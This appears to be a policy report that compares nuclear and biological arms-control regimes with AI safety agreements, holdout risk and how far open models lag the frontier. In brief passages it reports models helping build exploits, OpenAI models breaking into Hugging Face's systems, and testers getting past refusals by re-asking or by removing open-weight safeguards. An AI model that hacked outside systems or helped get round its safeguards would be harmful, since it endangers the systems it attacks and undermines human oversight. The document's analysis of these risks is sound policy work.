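### Why both sides of the AI debate cite these rules

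| Rule | Who wrote it | Who joined |
|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain | More than 120 states, but not France or China |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The United States and the Soviet Union, with changes won by states without weapons | 191 states, but not India, Pakistan or Israel |
| Suppliers' guidelines, 1978 | Exporting states | 48 governments |

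Advocates of starting with Washington and Beijing can cite the middle column, and advocates of a broad coalition can cite the right-hand one. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* attributes the regime to cooperation between the superpowers. Defense One presents the NPT as evidence that multilateral agreements can make the world safer, and Ryan values it for covering rivals as well as friends. These accounts are compatible because two rivals wrote most of the treaty's text, a small state had asked for it, and other states without nuclear weapons made it acceptable enough to be widely adopted.

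The NPT, however, mainly restrains states that did not yet have nuclear weapons, while the nuclear powers that drafted it kept theirs. Under a similar AI agreement, the United States and China would stop other countries from building frontier models while their own companies continued. That may be worth having if capabilities spread, but the pace norm is supposed to restrain the leaders.

### Why two enemies enforced the same rule

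Scholars used to explain the NPT either as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else or as a grand bargain that most states accepted willingly. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, combine the two in a game-theoretic model. In it, most states prefer a world in which few countries have nuclear weapons, provided their neighbours do without them too, but a few want the weapons regardless. The superpowers can force those few to stop, but this takes so many resources that they can do it only if nearly everyone else complies voluntarily.

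Early enforcement keeps later enforcement within what the superpowers are willing to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that coercing one state takes 3 units of effort and that the superpowers will together commit up to 30. Stopping five states determined to build weapons would take 15. If the superpowers let those five go ahead and forty neighbours then want weapons too, stopping the neighbours would take 120, which is more than the superpowers would commit.

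The superpowers also had to act together, because if only one had disciplined its friends, the other could have gained by arming its own. Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement collusion because the two governments reached it in private, sometimes disguised it, and made other states bear much of the cost. In 1977, for example, the Soviet Union told Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. American officials confirmed the report and pressed South Africa to stop.

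Coe and Vaynman tested the theory by studying the treaty's negotiation and compiling data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules. They found that the data fit the theory's predictions and concluded that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

Historians disagree about why the collusion began. Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers changed their minds after newly nuclear allies, France and China, became harder to control. In a review in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti finds this unconvincing. He gives more weight to the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States, which made both sides want a stable Europe, and to Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany.

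Nuti's account implies that collusion lasts only while it serves other goals. Balazs Szalontai's research on Soviet policy, which Nuti cites, supports this. Moscow pressed India hard over the NPT in the late 1960s because Indian objections might encourage West German ones. It did not criticise India's 1974 nuclear test. By then West Germany had signed the treaty, and a nuclear India could be useful against China.

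The United States made similar exceptions. When it failed to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from developing nuclear weapons, Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller found, it settled for promises not to test or reveal them. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Defense Secretary Harold Brown acknowledged that the United States still objected to Pakistan's programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

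In the same forum, Julia Macdonald asks whether a rising power such as China would share the Soviet Union's interest in collusion. For AI, the answer may depend on who would gain from the technology's spread. Chinese companies win users abroad by publishing many of their strongest models as open weights, while the Soviet Union gained little when more states acquired nuclear weapons.

### Whether the treaty slowed the spread

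In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten states have ever built them, and South Africa gave its weapons up. That is far fewer than Kennedy feared, but building the bomb is difficult and expensive, many countries had allies to protect them, and the forecast may have been wrong.

According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies article *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six of thirteen statistical studies found less proliferation among treaty members. The other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Researchers have few cases, and governments hide when their weapons programmes begin and end, so reclassifying one or two countries can change a result.

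Self-selection is a more serious problem, because governments choose whether to join. Suppose that 80 of 100 states have no interest in nuclear weapons and all join the treaty, while only four of the 20 that want weapons join. Suppose also that half of the states that want weapons start a programme, whether or not they are members. Two of the 84 members then have programmes, or about 2 per cent, compared with 8 of the 16 outsiders, or 50 per cent. Comparing these rates would make the treaty look extremely effective even though it had no effect.

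Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016. Treating each country in each year as a separate case, they estimated how likely it was to have ratified the treaty, given its circumstances, and then compared member cases with similar non-member ones. Members had a 1.14 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65 per cent for non-members. If those chances stayed constant for twenty years, about one member in five would start a programme, compared with three non-members in four.

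Matching accounts only for things researchers can observe. A government that secretly wants the bomb has a strong incentive to look like one that does not, so two countries can match on every observed measure and still differ in intention. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS considers this the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question.

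The comparison could also understate what the regime achieved. If the superpowers pressed outsiders as well as members, as Coe and Vaynman argue, some non-members refrained from proliferating because of the regime, and the gap between members and non-members is smaller than the regime's full effect. Together, the studies make it likely that the treaty and its enforcement reduced proliferation, but they don't establish by how much.

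An article in the CSIS series also points out that a leader who wants weapons may come to power in a country that has already joined the treaty. To get them, the leader would have to expel inspectors where other states could see it. This supports signing countries up before they have anything to give up, as advocates of a broad AI coalition recommend.

### States that stayed out or left

India objected that the treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons but barred others from having them. Pakistan would not join unless India did. Both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Israel has never joined. It neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, although experts generally agree that it has them.

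North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. China kept the UN Security Council from acting on the withdrawal until that test. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, North Korea is still the only state to have left, and no country has made nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections. The usual assessment, as *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* describes it, is that the NPT succeeded overall but failed in high-profile cases where a state was determined to get nuclear weapons.

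Iran has tested the regime while remaining a member. The IAEA's board found it in breach of its inspection agreement in June 2025. Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites that month and began a second war against it on 28 February 2026. Other governments may notice that Iran was attacked when it had inspectors and no bomb, while North Korea, which has nuclear weapons and doesn't have inspectors, was not. That gives a worried government a reason to want nuclear weapons, although the attacks also show that a state may be attacked before it gets them.

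### Slow disarmament and the 2026 conference

States without nuclear weapons have complained about the NPT since the beginning. Argentina called it "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. The world's arsenals have shrunk by more than four-fifths from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, mostly through American and Russian cuts, but none of the five recognised nuclear powers has come close to giving up its weapons. In 1995 the members made the treaty permanent. *A subtle call to greatness* attributes that decision to the unusual power of the United States after the Cold War, which allowed it to entrench a regime widely considered unjust.

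Frustration over disarmament led many states to support the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. It is also evident at the NPT's review conferences, which are held about every five years and decide by consensus. The 2015 conference failed after the United States objected to a plan for talks on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and the 2022 conference failed after Russia rejected text about the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied.

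Diplomats from 130 states met in New York in April and May 2026 to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and again failed to agree on a document. The immediate cause was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on the sentence and that Iran rejected it and also objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the document to a decision.

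Despite their disputes, the five nuclear powers had meanwhile cooperated to remove specific commitments from the text. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what disappeared or became weaker between the initial draft and the fourth revision, including criticism of larger and more modern arsenals, references to no first use of nuclear weapons, and references to a successor to the last treaty limiting American and Russian weapons. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure to reach consensus to this resistance and the war in Iran.

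The members are still legally bound by the treaty, and the next conference is due in 2031. Kimball (2026) writes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that support for the treaty is still strong in words but weak in follow-through. A regime can keep nearly all its members through three failed conferences, but those members have less and less reason to accept further duties, such as stricter inspections. Leading AI developers could face the same resentment if they ask others to hold back while they stay ahead.

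### The end of New START

The great powers limited their own arsenals through separate treaties. The last of these, New START, took effect in 2011, capped American and Russian deployed long-range warheads at 1,550 each, and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic. Russia refused to resume them after invading Ukraine and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, though it promised to respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

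Afterwards the two sides reportedly had an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). Moscow had offered to keep the main limits in place, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China (Kommersant, 2026, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*). In late September there was still no treaty limiting either arsenal, and the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

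On 19 November Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement contained no steps towards limits. Putin said it set no ambitious goals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). However, Xi's published remarks left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it negotiates.

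China has resisted because a freeze would keep it behind, a concern also raised in the debate on AI. It had about 600 warheads in early 2025, against roughly 3,700 in the American stockpile and 4,300 in the Russian one, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Trump told Fox News that when he asked China to stop building, Chinese officials asked whether he would cut 2,000 American weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union found limits easier to accept in the 1970s, when they were close to parity.

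### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a norm can fail even when great powers write it. Britain proposed a ban in 1969. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons that November after concluding that they added little to the country's nuclear forces. The United States and the Soviet Union then submitted identical drafts in 1971, as they had with the NPT. The convention bans developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons. It opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975 and now has nearly 190 members.

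The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Within about two years of signing, Soviet leaders had secretly expanded their biological weapons programme under cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

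In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but could not prove it. A clearer picture emerged only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet biological weapons programme had continued.

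The inspection protocol that the United States rejected in 2001 would have required states to declare facilities such as high-security laboratories and would have created an organisation to visit them and investigate suspected violations. American officials argued that inspectors would still miss a hidden programme and might expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence research.

The objection had some merit, because the equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and a violator needs little space and can clean up quickly. But the Soviet programme was enormous, and regular visits might have made it much harder to conceal. AI poses a similar difficulty, since a data centre can train a medical model one month and a dangerous one the next, though a data centre is easier to find than a small laboratory.

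The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union sponsored both the 1963 test ban and the 1972 biological weapons ban. All three kept the test ban, which they could check from a distance and which still allowed underground tests. The Soviet Union broke the biological weapons ban because nobody could check compliance and it still wanted the weapons it had agreed to give up.

### How these regimes do on the durability questions

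| Question | Test ban | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do those able to breach it accept it? | Three of the five nuclear powers of the 1960s did | Most did, but India, Pakistan and Israel did not | Nearly all did |
| Do they comply when it costs them? | It cost little | Mostly, among states without weapons | The Soviet Union did not |
| Does it spread? | To more than 120 states | To 191 states | To nearly 190 states |
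| Does it survive war or a change of government? | So far | So far, with growing strain | So far, still without inspections |

The NPT's best result came after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory, and by 1996 all three had joined the treaty and sent the warheads to Russia. The United States paid for much of the work, and in 1994 it joined Britain and Russia in promising to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014. A government asked to give up a strategic advantage in AI in exchange for similar assurances would have reason to doubt them.

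Much of the enforcement came from American pressure, which may not last either. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) argue in *The End of Inhibition?* that this pressure has helped keep the spread of nuclear weapons slow since 1945 but is becoming less effective.

States without nuclear weapons have had permanent duties since 1995, while the agreed limits on the largest arsenals lapsed in 2026 because the two governments involved did not replace them. An AI agreement could avoid that imbalance by making the leading developers' obligations last as long as everyone else's, or by releasing other members from theirs if the leaders let their own limits expire.

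## How much damage a single holdout can do

How much harm a holdout does depends on how everyone's efforts combine, and that differs between the reporting, testing and pace norms. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it still restrains most other states. The campaign to eradicate smallpox would have failed if even one holdout had let the virus survive, because it could have spread from there to other countries.

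### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Economists used to treat the amount of a public good as the sum of what each person contributes. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other cases. A sea wall around a low island is a weakest-link good if each citizen builds the stretch along their own land, because the sea comes in over the lowest stretch. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, as when several batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit is enough.

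The economist Scott Barrett applied the distinction to problems between countries in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Slowing climate change depends on total effort, because a country that keeps polluting does not cancel the cuts others make. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link, so countries that had been free of the disease for decades still had to guard against it until the last natural case, in Somalia in 1977. Rich countries therefore had a selfish reason to pay for vaccination in poor ones.

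Free riding is less tempting with a weakest-link good, because a citizen who neglects the wall floods their own land too. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer had players contribute in turn and found the least free riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot ones. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows mathematically that when a good depends mostly on the lowest contributors, countries can design arrangements that each has reason to keep and that leave none worse off. But the model starts with identical countries, and a developer that expects to win a race may choose to be the weakest link.

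### Ten developers and one holdout

An invented example shows the effect of one holdout when efforts add up. Ten developers each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year, and a safety norm cuts that to 0.2 per cent for each developer that complies. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 minus the product of each developer's chance of avoiding one. With no compliance, that is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18.3 per cent. With one holdout, it is 1 − 0.98 × 0.998<sup>9</sup>, or about 3.7 per cent.

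| Who complies | Chance of a disaster in one year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18% | 87% |
| Nine of the ten | 3.7% | 32% |
| All ten | 2.0% | 18% |

If nine of ten developers comply, the norm achieves about nine-tenths of its possible benefit, so it is well worth having without the tenth. But the holdout then accounts for more than half of the remaining risk, and makes a large difference over ten years.

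The result also depends on who the holdout is. Suppose one leading developer has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster and the other nine have 1 per cent each, and that the norm again cuts each chance to a tenth. If all ten comply, the yearly risk is 2.0 per cent. It rises to 2.9 per cent if one of the nine holds out, but to 11.8 per cent if the leading developer does. A norm that nine of the ten developers follow could therefore remove nearly all the avoidable risk or less than half of it.

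This arithmetic applies to a testing norm when the danger is an accident, such as a model escaping its developer's control. Tests that catch a fault at one company reduce the total risk, whatever the other nine do.

A holdout does even less damage to a reporting norm. If three developers run into the same fault and only one reports it, everyone still gets the warning, so for common faults the norm works like a best-shot good. The damage is greater when the holdout has the most capable model, because other developers may not have run into that model's faults yet.

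### When one release is enough

When the danger is misuse, a testing norm is a weakest-link good, meaning that its protection depends on the least careful developer. If nine developers block requests for help with a biological weapon and the tenth does not, a person who wants that help will use the tenth developer's model.

Open weights make this problem permanent. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that users can remove a published model's safeguards and run copies that nobody can monitor. Safeguards barely hindered the institute's own tests, in which DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a hacking task and the testers asked again. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, would help develop software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did.

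According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the next version, GLM-5.3, turned security fixes for Firefox into working one-click attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them.

A holdout behind the frontier adds less danger than one at the front, though. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on attacking 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, it never gained full control of its target. The strongest models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with no active defenders, Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models succeeded six and seven times.

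AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses before open models can exploit them. Open models can also help defenders. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, says the company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Henry Papadatos of the AI safety organisation SaferAI thinks the general argument that open models help defenders is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week and a hospital cannot.

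Both exchanges appear in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The article also reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of models for hacking risk do not so far cover open ones. A single holdout matters most for open releases.

### How a holdout undoes a limit on pace

A pace norm is meant to delay the first dangerous system, and the delay ends when any developer builds one. The norm is therefore a weakest-link good. Suppose the leaders are six months from a dangerous capability and a holdout is seven months behind them. If only the leaders pause, the holdout reaches the capability in month 13, whether the pause lasts one year or ten, so the pause delays the capability by at most seven months, the length of the leaders' lead.

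The leaders would probably resume before a rival caught up. If they resumed once their lead had shrunk to three months, the pause would last four months. A holdout that causes others to resume adds much more risk than its own work creates. In the ten-developer example, one holdout raised the yearly risk only from 2.0 to 3.7 per cent because the other nine still complied. If there is an even chance that all nine stop complying, the expected risk is about 11 per cent.

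Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that if Chinese companies are level or close behind, companies in both countries are likely to feel more pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments may hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic competes with those companies and uses the argument to call for tighter export controls, but politicians have already reasoned the same way. On 15 September 2026, days after Amodei called for a slowdown, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its competitive edge to China (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). He said this although no Chinese company had overtaken an American one, so a holdout can stop a norm on the pace of development from starting if governments merely expect it to race.

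Several writers think this fear is exaggerated. Abu Baker (2026) argues in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* that American companies could slow down for a month without risking their lead, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could begin without an international agreement. This fits the example above, in which a short pause uses up only part of the lead, but the argument does not apply to a pause that needs to last for years.

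A pause buys more time if it also slows a holdout that relies on American models. If the holdout's progress fell to 60 per cent of its former speed when the leaders stopped, it would reach the dangerous capability after almost 22 months, and the pause would have bought nearly 16 months. tilmanr and Schaeffer want American companies to slow down together even if no deal with China is possible. They would focus on stopping distillation, because it probably contributes a lot to Chinese models and looks fixable. How far Chinese progress depends on American technology is disputed. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that American officials assert DeepSeek trained its V4 model on smuggled Nvidia chips, and notes that DeepSeek's own report does not mention which chips it used.

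In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts less weight on the American lead in months and argues that the real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China. That advantage becomes more useful as AI improves, because computing power can run AI researchers and their experiments. A country with it could slow down and still speed up again faster than its rival. Parrack acknowledges that the argument weakens if China pools its computing power and the United States can't, or if export controls fail. The argument addresses the fear of losing the race, but the American reserve of computing power may not help if the holdout builds a system that nobody can control.

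### How far behind the followers are

An agreement among today's leading developers covers everyone who matters only until others can build models as capable as the leaders' current ones. Chinese models lag the frontier by an average of seven months and open-weight models by four. Recent tests roughly match these averages, but the results vary with the task. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found a longer lag on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

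| Models compared with the frontier | Ability tested | Source | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General | CAISI | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | CAISI | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | AISI | 4–7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | Epoch AI | 6–7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | General | Abu Baker's commenter | 6 |
| Open models | Public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 |
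| Open models | Private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 |

If these lags hold, open models will match the best public models of December 2026 between April and October 2027. AISI estimates a shorter lag for hacking than the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025, but warns that open models may not reproduce the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. Anthropic thinks Chinese companies are beginning to withhold their best models, which would lengthen the open-weight lag.

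*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap between the best Chinese and American models at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. A gap that small could still reflect a lag of several months. On Epoch AI's index, the average gap between open and closed models this year was 8 points on scores of around 155, or about 5 per cent, and it took four months to close.

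### How many companies are near the frontier

In May 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155 and 159 on Epoch AI's index, and models from Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai scored between 150 and 152. With at least seven companies within ten points of the leader, ten developers is a plausible number.

The Chinese part of the list changes quickly. Gul names fifteen Chinese companies with their own models, some with unexpected origins. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund's side project. Xiaomi, which makes phones and household devices, released its first models in 2025, and within a year they handled nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter. Gul points out that China would remain at the frontier even if one or two of its companies fell behind. For the same reason, persuading one or two of them to accept a pace norm would not remove the pressure on American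 companies.

Other states could also build frontier models together. Abecassis and colleagues propose that middle powers pool their computing, researchers and data, much as European countries pooled resources to build Airbus aircraft. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Half a million chips would be several times the 79,000 that the G7 countries other than the United States had in large clusters in October 2025, but still fewer than half of the American total then. States that joined such a project mainly to be independent of Washington and Beijing might not accept a norm that the two had written without them.

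### The falling cost of catching up

Matching an old model costs much less than leading the field. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the requirement fell nearly threefold each year, and cheaper chips reduced the cost further.

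Recent models suggest that followers can do even better. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. Five months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5's score with about a ninth to a twelfth as many operations. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, and Kimi may have learned from American models. But other companies that want last year's ability can also learn from those models, so the comparison is fair for estimating who could become a holdout.

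Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the largest training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. If the computing needed to reach a given level of capability keeps halving every eight months and chip prices stay the same, matching the leading 2025 model in 2028 would cost about $22 million, or 1/300 of the cost of the largest 2028 run. Hundreds of companies could pay that, though few could pay for the largest run.

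Running costs matter for misuse because somebody who downloads a model pays only to run it. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. At that rate the price would fall about fifteenfold in a year. DeepSeek V4 Pro did the work of an older Claude model for $0.28 per task instead of $12.50. These are advertised prices, which may not reflect the real cost of computing. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer match frontier performance within a year. By then the possible violators include ordinary users, and a norm among developers does not bind them.

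### Whether to hurry or to widen the group

Some people conclude that the leaders should agree before capability spreads further. The rising cost of leading supports them on the pace norm, since only a few companies can set the pace and newcomers mostly catch up with old models. A leaders' pact could therefore work for years if the followers stay behind. But there is little time to agree on testing. WAICO took about a year to go from proposal to signature, and the landmine treaty took fourteen months from Axworthy's invitation. If a testing pact takes as long, others will have models as capable as today's before it begins.

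Others would include future developers from the start, because a norm on dangerous releases has to cover every company capable of one. But nobody in 2025 could have known to invite a food-delivery company such as Meituan. One solution is to apply the norm to any model above a threshold, whoever builds it. The usual threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would not work, because Kimi K2.5 took less than a tenth of that and still scored close to GPT-5. A threshold based on what a model can do would be harder to avoid, but someone would have to test each model to see whether the norm applied.

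Agreements with governments are another way to include companies that do not exist yet. An agreement with Beijing could cover all fifteen companies Gul names and any that enter later, if Beijing enforced it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have to recruit each company separately to a pact of their own.

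## What AI agreements have achieved so far

Companies and governments have already tried most of the starting points in this debate. The table groups the main AI agreements since 2023 by who started them.

| Started by | Agreement | Members | Content | Checking | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, with Britain and South Korea | Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | Publish a safety framework and stop if a risk is too high | None | 12 frameworks by the end of 2025 |
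| Companies, with the White House | Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | 6 companies | Four layers of internal and outside control | An auditor each company hires | Deadlines in December and January |
| Companies, with King Charles | Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | No list | Ten general principles | None | Too early to tell |
| The G7 | Hiroshima Process, 2023 | 7 countries and the EU | Code of conduct for developers | Companies' own reports | 20 organisations reported in the first round |
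| The United States and allies | Network of AI safety institutes, 2024 | 9 countries and the EU | Shared testing methods | Joint tests | Better methods, no power over developers |
| Britain | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Recognises catastrophic risks | None | A scientific report and more summits |
| France | Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 countries | Inclusive and sustainable AI | None | The United States and Britain refused |
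| India | New Delhi declaration, 2026 | More than 90 countries | Voluntary initiatives | None | No concrete commitments |
| UN General Assembly | Scientific panel and global dialogue, 2025 | All UN members | Yearly reports and talks | None | No rules |
| The United States and China | AI dialogue, 2024 | 2 countries | Talks on risks | None | One statement on nuclear weapons |

### What companies have promised

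At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, stating which risks it considered intolerable, how it would test for them and what it would do as a model came close to them. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds.

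METR, a group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks at the end of 2025. All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments, so 60 per cent of the signatories had done the easiest part of what they promised. The twelve include Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, the five developers with the most computing power. None of the three Chinese signatories (Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI) was on METR's list, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI never signed. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, made separate promises on safety testing and openness through an industry alliance in China.

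It is harder to count how many companies kept to their frameworks, because each one writes its own and judges its own compliance. There have been some visible lapses. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, promised a final version within three months and took about six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, several weeks before it published a safety document for the model. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise, and Google replied that it was honouring its commitments.

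The companies have also rewritten their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while others went ahead. Both changes reflect the concern that restraint by some companies may not work if others hold out, and neither required a rival to break an agreement first. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 shows that a company sometimes accepts a burden its rivals don't share, but its Seoul promise gave outsiders no way to confirm when it should stop or restart.

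The best measurement of compliance covers an earlier set of pledges. Sixteen companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House from 2023 onwards, and in 2025 Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored them on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52 per cent, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft. These scores probably understate compliance because a company may do more than it discloses, but outsiders can hold companies accountable only for what they can see.

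### The White House accord and the Dumfries House Principles

On 29 September 2026, after several months in which AI models had broken into outside systems, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

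- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including hacking, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find

The accord's terms are more specific than anything in the Seoul commitments, and outside auditing is new for most of the signatories. But the accord creates no legal duty, though it leaves room for later laws. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

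Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they will audit against. The auditors will also report to the board of the company that pays them. A published audit that found a serious fault would be strong evidence that the accord had changed something, but six unpublished audits that found no faults would be almost no evidence of that.

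The Dumfries House Principles, which the Ditchley Foundation published at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, are far more general. King Charles had gathered AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and confidential talks followed. Participants came from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as from government, universities and charities. The ten principles include human accountability, "prudence at the frontier" and fair sharing of benefits and burdens, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) adds that people are to remain responsible for the most consequential decisions.

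The foundation did not intend the ten AI rules as a regulatory system. Faisal (2026) points out in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* that they have no list of signatories or means of enforcement, so nobody can say which companies have accepted them. A small group of the most capable companies met in private over three months and produced a text about as demanding as a summit declaration.

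### What closed groups of states have built

The G7 countries began the Hiroshima Process under Japan's presidency in 2023, and that October they published eleven principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Companies that follow the code test their models before and after release, publish the results and share information about incidents. In 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, began collecting companies' accounts of how they apply the code. Twenty organisations answered in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The OECD publishes the answers without checking them. Around fifty countries have since joined a looser G7 "friends" group, which widens the code's audience but adds no duties.

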